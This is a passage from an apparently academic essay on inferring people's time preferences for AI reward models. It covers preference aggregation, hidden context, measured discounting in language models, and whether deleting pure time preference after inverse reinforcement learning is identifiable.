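The effective rate falls because the impatient half contributes almost nothing to the average after a century. The pool therefore looks hyperbolic even though nobody in it discounts hyperbolically. The calculation is the same as Sozou's, with different people in place of different possible hazards. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) cites a general proof by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv that a weighted average of exponential discount functions with different rates is always present-biased. According to *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016), Jackson and Yariv also showed that if a group evaluates a shared stream of consumption with a utility function that respects unanimous preferences, that function must either follow one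 member's preferences or be time-inconsistent.

Averaging weights only approximates what a Bradley-Terry fit does with pooled data. Suppose each person always takes the offer that is worth more to her. The patient half will choose any gift above £272 in 100 years over £100 now, while the impatient half will do so only if the gift is above about £110,000. People split evenly at every amount in between. Those comparisons alone imply that £300 and £100,000 in 100 years are both worth exactly £100 now. But everyone prefers the £100,000 to the £300, so no set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

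Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove what happens instead. If every pair of options is equally likely to appear, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that uses the average share of comparisons each option wins. The result depends on which other options the developers include. Here the two groups choose among £100 now, £1,000 in 100 years and two other gifts in 100 years:

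| The two other gifts | Average win rate of £100 now | Average win rate of £1,000 in 100 years | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 and £400 | 50% | 83% | £1,000 in 100 years |
| £2,000 and £5,000 | 50% | 17% | £100 now |

The people and their discount rates are the same in both rows, so averaging their weights would make the £1,000 worth £184 now in either case. A reward model could therefore appear patient or impatient depending on which offers its training data contains.

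### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but that the model doesn't receive as input, such as the identity of the person answering. For dated outcomes, it also includes that person's discount rate, doubts about survival and forecast of growth.

Some hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. Outcomes at different dates break this condition because people disagree more about later benefits. The two groups above agree about £100 today, but their weights on a gift in 100 years differ by a factor of about 400.

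The same work proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a case in which the pooled comparisons look like complete indifference although one option has the highest average reward. This happens because a comparison counts each person's preference once, however strong it is. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about grants for poor students because most of its users are well off and would rather see something else. The preferences of a minority who cared intensely about people living 100 years from now could be outweighed in the same way.

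Their proposed remedy is a model that gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had judged how helpful a chatbot's responses were and others how harmless. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness judgements alone, 77% when it was trained on harmlessness judgements alone, and 53% when it was trained on both. Such a model should give a wide spread of scores for gifts in 100 years, but it wouldn't show whether the people at the low end were impatient or doubted that anyone would be there to benefit.

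*MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each subpopulation. If the mixture separated the two groups, it could in principle recover a 1% curve and a 7% curve instead of the misleading hyperbola, but each curve would still combine all four components.

It is also hard to know whether there are two groups at all. An even split between £100 now and a later gift could come from two opposed camps, from people who each choose at random, or from people who have no preference and answer only because they have to. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same person twice can reveal the camps. If different people disagree half the time but nobody ever changes her own answer, the disagreement comes entirely from stable differences between people. Letting people decline to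 choose reveals how many have no preference. The proof assumes that a person's second answer is independent of her first, given her stable preferences, which fails if she remembers what she said. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on simulated data.

Response times could supply some of the missing information about how strongly people feel, since people tend to decide faster when they find one option much better. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate average utility and assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies a similar model to people's choices between sums of money paid on different dates. Adding response times reduced the share of choices the model predicted wrongly from 7.5% to 6.3%. But a fast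 answer from the donor would show only that she strongly prefers the earlier gift, not why she prefers it.

### Reward models and dated outcomes in practice

Real training data may contain few comparisons like the donor's, because an annotator who picks the better of two chatbot responses is usually not choosing between benefits at stated dates. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' wellbeing, points out that preference labels come from single sessions and that developers rarely measure outcomes over longer periods.

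A reward model will still produce a score for "£500 in 50 years", but that score may depend little on annotators' choices. Developers usually build reward models from language models pretrained on large amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different base models had systematically different values, even when the researchers controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that ten open reward models differed greatly from one another and were sensitive to prompt wording.

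Neither study tested trade-offs over time, and nobody appears to have published a direct test of reward models on pairs of dated outcomes. A simple test would be to find the later sum that scores the same as £100 now, then repeat the search with descriptions that guarantee survival or hold income fixed.

### How language models choose between dated sums

There are several measurements of time discounting in language models. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the later sum at which each model was indifferent. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly. The hyperbolic fit was generally better for larger models, though the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

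Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the discount curve can't establish this unless its steepness is also known. A benefit five years away keeps 17% of its weight under hyperbolic discounting with an α of 1 per year, but 82% under exponential discounting at 4% per year. The shape could also have several causes, including imitating human discounting and averaging over writers with different constant rates.

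Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave four models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. For the two Qwen models, they then varied the later sums to find the amount at which each answer changed. In the table, k is the steepness of a hyperbolic discount curve.

| Chooser | k per day | Days until a sum loses half its value |
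|---|---|---|
| Human control group | 0.013 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B, median after varying the later sums | 0.018 | 56 |

Qwen3-4B looks about five times as patient as people by one method and less patient than people by the other. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it often chose the immediate money no matter how much larger the delayed amount was. For example, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 now.

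Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on choices between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A newer version of Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first. The best models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum every time when it came second and 23% of the time when it came first.

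Small models can get the direction of discounting wrong. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting and found that Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays. Qwen3-8B required more, as people do, but discounted only weakly over short delays.

Instructions don't reliably change these choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount from 13 to 20 cents in one week. They told the models to focus on the future in some prompts and on the present in others. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini adjusted their choices strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to focus on the future.

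Changing a model's internal activity has a larger effect. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, calculated the average difference in Qwen3-32B's activity between short-term and long-term answers, then added or subtracted it while the model advised a user on offers of money. Without this steering, the later sum had to be 2.7 times the earlier one before the model recommended waiting, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Strong steering raised this ratio to 8.3 in one direction and lowered it to 1.1 in the other. Mráz and Shenk warn that the long-term answers were also more abstract and less urgent, so the difference may reflect more than time.

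These studies show how finished models choose, but not why the people behind the training data made their choices. A model's answers reflect its pretraining text, its later training and the wording of the prompt, and none of the studies traced a model's discounting back to annotators' comparisons. Even a perfectly stable discount curve would still only estimate the total weight W(t).

### Asking annotators for their reasons

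Developers could also ask annotators to write down why they preferred an outcome. If the donor writes that people in 50 years will be richer, she points to the growth effect, which developers couldn't infer from her choice alone. Some respondents in the survey by Cropper and colleagues gave reasons that matched a component, such as uncertainty about the future.

However, a written reason doesn't show how large a component is. The donor could write the same sentence whether her growth effect was 0.5% a year or 2.1%. A learner also needs to know how people produce the reasons they write. This raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, because any set of reasons fits any preference under some rule for producing reasons.

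Some reasons may be rationalisations, invented after the choice and with no influence on it. Many participants in Enke and colleagues' experiments misjudged the effect of a long delay. Someone who makes this mistake is unlikely to report an arithmetic error and may instead give a sensible reason, such as doubt about the future. A learner that treated that reason as accurate would record a hazard.

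Language models give clear examples of explanations that don't match choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin patient and offered it $47 now or a larger sum in 160 days. It took the $47 when the later sum was $924 and waited when it was $925, but both times it gave reasons for taking the money now. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, DeepSeek first justified its choice by the difference between the two sums. When asked how it knew, it replied that it had no preferences, no sense of time and no use for money. These results are a reason not to let a language model fill in the explanations that annotators leave out, though they aren't evidence about human annotators.

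Giving the reward model people's stated reasons along with the outcomes would probably improve its predictions, because people who mention doubt about the later benefit are likely to choose the earlier one. That correlation would appear even if the doubt were a rationalisation, so we can't infer from it what people would choose without the doubt.

It is better to treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. If the donor says she chose the £100 because later households will be richer, the developers can offer her the same choice with a later household that is no richer. Under Reading B, she would now take the £100 in about one choice in ten, instead of about seven in ten. If she still takes it about seven times in ten, expected growth didn't drive her choice. Reasons can help developers decide which extra comparisons to collect from each person, as long as the developers also test some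 components that the person didn't mention.

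## Removing one component from a learned preference

Developers may not want a system to act on every part of the preferences it has learned. Suppose a system has learned the donor's preferences from her choices and will now manage a fund for her. Its developers believe that a benefit shouldn't count for less just because it comes later, so they want to remove pure time preference and leave the rest unchanged.

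At a discount rate of 4% a year, a benefit in 100 years has 0.018 times the weight of the same benefit now, so the donor would give up £100 now only for about £5,460 or more then. The table shows this weight after the developers set the rate of one component to zero.

| Component removed | Weight after 100 years, Reading A | Weight after 100 years, Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0.018 |
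| Pure time preference | 1 | 0.018 |
| Existence uncertainty | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Growth effect | 0.018 | 0.150 |
| Partiality | 0.018 | 0.074 |

Under Reading A, deleting pure time preference makes £100 in 100 years worth as much as £100 today. Under Reading B, the deletion has no effect because the donor had no pure time preference. The two readings fit the donor's past choices equally well, but the system's resulting weights differ by a factor of 55.

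If the developers wrongly assume Reading A, they also delete the donor's doubt that the recipients will exist, her judgement that richer people gain less from an extra pound, and her attachment to the people around her. If they wrongly assume Reading B, they leave all of her impatience in place. Under a mixed reading, deleting pure time preference raises the weight to a value in between, such as 0.050 if it makes up 1 point of the 4% or 0.368 if it makes up 3 points.

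### Changing the discount factor after learning the reward

Even a learner that is given the correct split between the components can go wrong if it also has to infer the rewards. Suppose it is given that a person's discount factor is 0.9 per period and that all of her discounting is pure time preference. She chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 1 now, and action B, which gives a reward of 1.2 next period. B is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 to her, slightly more than A. Without discounting, B would be worth 1.2, so removing her time preference should strengthen her preference for B.

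But the learner has to infer these payments from her choices, and potential shaping does not change those choices. Suppose the state that B leads to has potential h and every other state has potential zero. B then appears to pay 0.9h now and 1.2 − h next period.

| Potential h | B pays now | B pays next period | Value of B at 0.9 | Value of B without discounting | Choice without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
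| 0 (the true reward) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.2 | B |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 | B |
| 5 | 4.5 | −3.8 | 1.08 | 0.7 | A |
| −5 | −4.5 | 6.2 | 1.08 | 1.7 | B |

When h is 5, B is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 3.8 = 1.08, so this reward fits her choices as well as the true one does. If the developers then remove her impatience by setting the discount factor to 1, B's payments add up to 0.7 and the system switches to A, the earlier benefit. Without discounting, B is worth 1.2 − 0.1h, so any h above 2 reverses the choice.

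A learner would infer the rewards in the second row if it used zero as its anchor for the later period. It would conclude that she gets all her enjoyment from B immediately, so the deletion would have no delayed reward to affect. The anchor is an assumption about when she receives her reward, so a mistake in it matters once the developers change the discount factor.

### Skalse and Abate's theorems

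Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general in the paper that contains the gym example. They study people who follow softmax versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated rules, in environments where every sequence of decisions ends after a limited number of steps. The learner has unlimited data and knows the environment, the choice rule and the person's discount function. The problem comes from changing that discount function, unlike in their earlier results on misspecification, where the learner had the wrong discount factor.

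Theorem 8 applies whenever the old and new discount functions differ at some delay short enough to occur. In that case, there is at least one environment where, for every possible true reward, another reward predicts the same behaviour under the old discount function but different behaviour under the new one. The learner can't distinguish the two rewards, so it can't determine what the person would do if she discounted differently.

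Theorem 9 extends the result from that one environment to nearly all environments. It requires only that the person's actions affect her chance of reaching at least one state before the end, and that the two discount functions treat the first step differently. Deleting a discount factor of 0.9 meets the second condition because the weight on the next period rises from 0.9 to 1. Deleting hyperbolic discounting also meets it. But if someone gives full weight to the next five periods and none to anything later, removing that time limit doesn't change the weight on the next period, so only Theorem 8 applies.

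Two softmax choosers can differ by a negligible amount, but both theorems also show that a different course of action can be best under the rival reward. This happens when developers learn a reward from someone with one discount function, then optimize it with an exponential discount factor that doesn't match hers. Not discounting means setting that factor to 1, as in the switch from B to A.

These are worst-case theorems, like the earlier ones on misspecification, and many of the rival rewards are as implausible as the one with an h of 5. But to exclude them, the learner needs an assumption about what rewards can look like, and it can't get that assumption from her choices.

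### What a learner can still predict

Economists have studied the same problem for many other kinds of change. They call a prediction about behaviour under changed conditions a counterfactual, and they say it is identified if every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which changes have identified counterfactuals.

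A learner can make some useful predictions without knowing why a person discounts the future. It can predict how people will respond when an action's payoff rises by an amount fixed in advance, as with a college tuition subsidy, or when one of their options disappears, as long as the remaining options lead to the same states as before. For example, it can predict what a donor would do if a charity paid her a fixed sum to open a fund, provided it knows what that sum is worth in the units of her reward.

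Percentage changes to payoffs usually fail the test. In a study of American farmland, Kalouptsidi and her co-authors compared two versions of a model of farmers' decisions. Both predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted changes in opposite directions when the researchers raised the cost of replanting crops, as a fertilizer tax might.

Deleting time preference is a change in the discount factor, and a footnote in the same paper gives the condition for predicting its effect. Let F_a be the matrix of transition probabilities when the person takes action a, and F_J the matrix for a reference action. If γ is the old discount factor and γ′ the new one, the prediction is identified only if, for every action a,

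(I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹ = (I − γ′F_a)(I − γ′F_J)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this out gives

(γ − γ′)(F_J − F_a) = 0

The two discount factors are different, so F_a must equal F_J. Without further assumptions about rewards, the learner can therefore predict the effect of deleting time preference only if the person's actions do not affect what happens next. In that case, time preference never affected her choices. This result agrees with Theorem 9, even though the economists' model has no final period.

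The trivial estimator uses the logarithms of choice probabilities as rewards. If the discount factor and the transition probabilities stay the same, even this estimator gives the correct difference in value between any two plans, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

The donor's fund illustrates both the result and its limit. Suppose her discount factor is 0.5 and the fund is certain to survive. If the reward for spending the money is set to zero, her choices imply rewards of −1.15 for opening the fund and 2.20 for giving the money away a year later. Ignoring the random part of her tastes, the plan of opening the fund and then giving has a value of −1.15 + 0.5 × 2.20 = −0.05, slightly worse than spending. The trivial rewards are −0.69 for opening, −0.69 for spending and −0.11 for giving,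 and they also make the plan 0.05 worse than spending. But if the developers raise the discount factor to 1, the plan becomes 1.05 better than spending under the first set of rewards and 0.11 worse under the trivial ones, so the learner can no longer determine whether the donor would gain from the plan.

### Correcting a belief

The developers may also want to change the hazard and the growth effect, because the donor may have the facts wrong. They should replace her estimates with better ones instead of deleting them, since a hazard of zero, for example, would mean that the recipients are certain to exist.

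Suppose that Reading B is true and that the best available estimates are 0.1% for the hazard, not 0.5%, and 1% for growth (g), not 1.4%. The developers should change g but keep the donor's elasticity of 1.5, because it partly expresses a value. This lowers her growth effect from 2.1% to 1.5%. With both corrections, her total rate is 3%, and a benefit in 100 years has a weight of 0.050 instead of 0.018.

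The developers need to know what an estimate was before they replace it. Otherwise the system may count the same doubt twice. Suppose it learns the weight of 0.018 from the donor's choices and then multiplies it by its own estimate of the chance that the recipients will exist, which is 61% for a hazard of 0.5% a year over 100 years. Under Reading B, the 0.018 already includes the donor's doubt that the recipients will exist, so the resulting weight of 0.011 is too low. Under Reading A, the multiplication is correct because the donor took the recipients' existence for granted.

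Correcting a belief also changes the transition probabilities, and a learned reward may not predict choices correctly after that change either. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find an exception for events outside a person's control. If a known formula describes how those events affect her payoff, and the events vary enough in the data, the learner can predict how she would respond to new odds. A growth forecast could meet these conditions, because the donor doesn't influence growth and the usual utility function gives the value of an extra pound at each level of income. A new hazard for her own fund is harder to handle, because whether she has a fund to lose depends on her choices.

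Learned rewards sometimes carry over to new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A controller that had learned only to imitate good walking failed completely. With a reward learned by adversarial IRL, the ant developed a new way to crawl. But the method's guarantee doesn't cover random transitions, so the experiment is weak evidence about hazards.

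### Which values to keep

The developers have to take a moral position on whether to delete pure time preference or partiality, because better forecasts can't settle the question. That position is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't infer such assumptions from behaviour.

The best-known objection to pure time preference comes from Frank Ramsey. In his 1928 paper on saving, he called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and, as a separate charge, blamed it on a weak imagination. If the donor's time preference comes from a failure to imagine the future, it is a mistake, and deleting it brings her choices closer to her own values. But deleting it overrides her preference if she has imagined the future clearly and still prefers the present.

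Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the usual reasons for discounting are about other things that tend to accompany the passage of time. For example, predictions about the distant future are more often wrong, and later people may be richer. He thought we should discount for uncertainty or wealth directly, by as much as each case warrants, and that a later date is no more a reason to neglect someone than a greater distance is. His objection doesn't depend on how people came to discount. On Parfit's view, the developers should delete δ and keep the hazard and the growth effect, using the best available estimates.

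Economists who want to keep pure time preference often appeal to consumer sovereignty, the principle that policy should follow people's own preferences rather than those of experts. A similar argument appeals to democracy, since a government that refuses to discount the future overrules citizens who do. William Nordhaus objected to the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% partly because it ignored the returns people require on their savings. He used 1.5%, which leaves 22% of a benefit's weight after 100 years, compared with 90% at Stern's rate. Peres's *Social Discounting and the Tragedy of the Horizon* identifies the rate of pure time preference as one source of economists' disagreement about the cost of carbon emissions. Philosophers have mostly opposed using market rates, but in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, Kelleher (2024) thinks they have refuted only three of the four reasons economists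 give for using them.

The democratic argument gives less support to pure time preference than it seems to. Barnfield (2026), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, describes how citizens' preference for policies that bring benefits sooner creates a difficulty for legislators. That preference, like the donor's 4%, combines several components. If it comes from doubt that governments will keep their promises, respecting voters means making the promises more credible, not giving later people less weight. Consumer sovereignty is also most convincing when people bear the consequences of their own choices. People born in 2100 can't vote or save today, so neither elections nor interest rates reflect what they want.

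Peres defends a way to respect collective decisions without settling the discount rate. A government can take a target from a binding agreement, such as the Paris Agreement, and calculate the carbon price needed to meet it. This works only where people have already agreed on a target, and the donor and her fund have not agreed on one.

Partiality has stronger defenders. Even Parfit accepted that people may give priority to their own children, but he thought that the weight given to more distant kin should level off above zero, because strangers count for something, and that no such discount should apply to grave harms. Under Reading B, partiality reduces the weight given to future people by 1.4% a year, leaving 1.5% of it after 300 years. If the weight instead levelled off at a quarter, which it reaches after 99 years, people 300 years from now would get 17 times as much. Developers who agree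 with Parfit would therefore make this component level off instead of removing it.

Mogensen responds to Parfit's objections and argues that discounting for kinship makes most sense for decisions that concern the global community. A stranger alive today may be no more closely related to the donor than a stranger in 2150, but today's population as a whole is more closely related to its children than to its remote descendants. He also asks whether such discounting is obligatory or only permissible. If it is permissible, a system can respect the donor's partiality without imposing any on people who have none, whereas if it is obligatory, the developers might have to add partiality to some people's preferences.

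Greene attributes the neglect of future generations to social distance and considers the focus on pure time preference misplaced. If Greene is right, Reading B describes most people, and removing pure time preference would hardly change what they want for later generations, however good the arguments against pure time preference are. The important question would be whether to keep partiality.

### Acting without knowing the split

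Developers who can't identify the components can still reach some safe conclusions. They should find every explanation that fits the data under their stated assumptions, remove the component from each one, and act only where all the results agree.

*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this kind for economic models. Without listing every reward function that fits, a computer searches for the ones that make the outcome of interest as small and as large as possible. If the outcome is a single number that varies smoothly with the rewards, every value in between is also possible, so these two extremes give the full range. The method also allows for error from limited data.

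Even a mild assumption about the rewards can be enough to determine which action is better without discounting. In the example with actions A and B, suppose no payment is negative. B appears to pay 0.9h now and 1.2 − h next period, so h must be between 0 and 1.2. Without discounting, B is then worth between 1.08 and 1.2, which is more than the 1 from A. The developers still don't know the exact rewards, but they know that B remains the better choice.

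An unnoticed assumption can also determine a study's conclusion. An earlier study compared three types of export subsidy and found that subsidies on export revenue gave the highest return and subsidies on the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues could confirm this ranking with weaker assumptions, but only by assuming that the amount a firm recovers when it stops exporting doesn't vary with its circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidies on the cost of starting to export could give the highest return.

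If the developers are unsure of the discount factor, they can treat it as another unknown, as *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) suggests. The range must then cover every combination of discount factor and rewards that fits the data.

Suppose the system deletes the donor's pure time preference and then has to choose between £100 now and £1,000 in 100 years. Her choices show only that her total rate is 4%. The table adds one assumption at a time.

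| Assumptions | Possible pure time preference | Value of the £1,000 after the deletion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No component is negative | 0 to 4% | £18 to £1,000 | Unknown |
| Also, the hazard is at least 0.1% and the growth effect at least 1% | 0 to 2.9% | £18 to £333 | Unknown |
| Also, pure time preference is at most 1% | 0 to 1% | £18 to £50 | £100 now |

With only the first assumption, the later gift is better if pure time preference is above 1.7% a year and worse if it is below. That assumption is enough to decide some other choices. A gift in 100 years is better than £100 now if it is over £5,460, and worse if it is under £100, however the 4% is divided.

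The 1% limit in the last row could come from asking the donor a question that tells her to suppose the other three components don't apply. The decision to take the £100 would then depend on the assumption that she believed this when she answered, and the developers should report that assumption alongside the decision. If they aren't willing to rely on it, the system should leave this choice to her.
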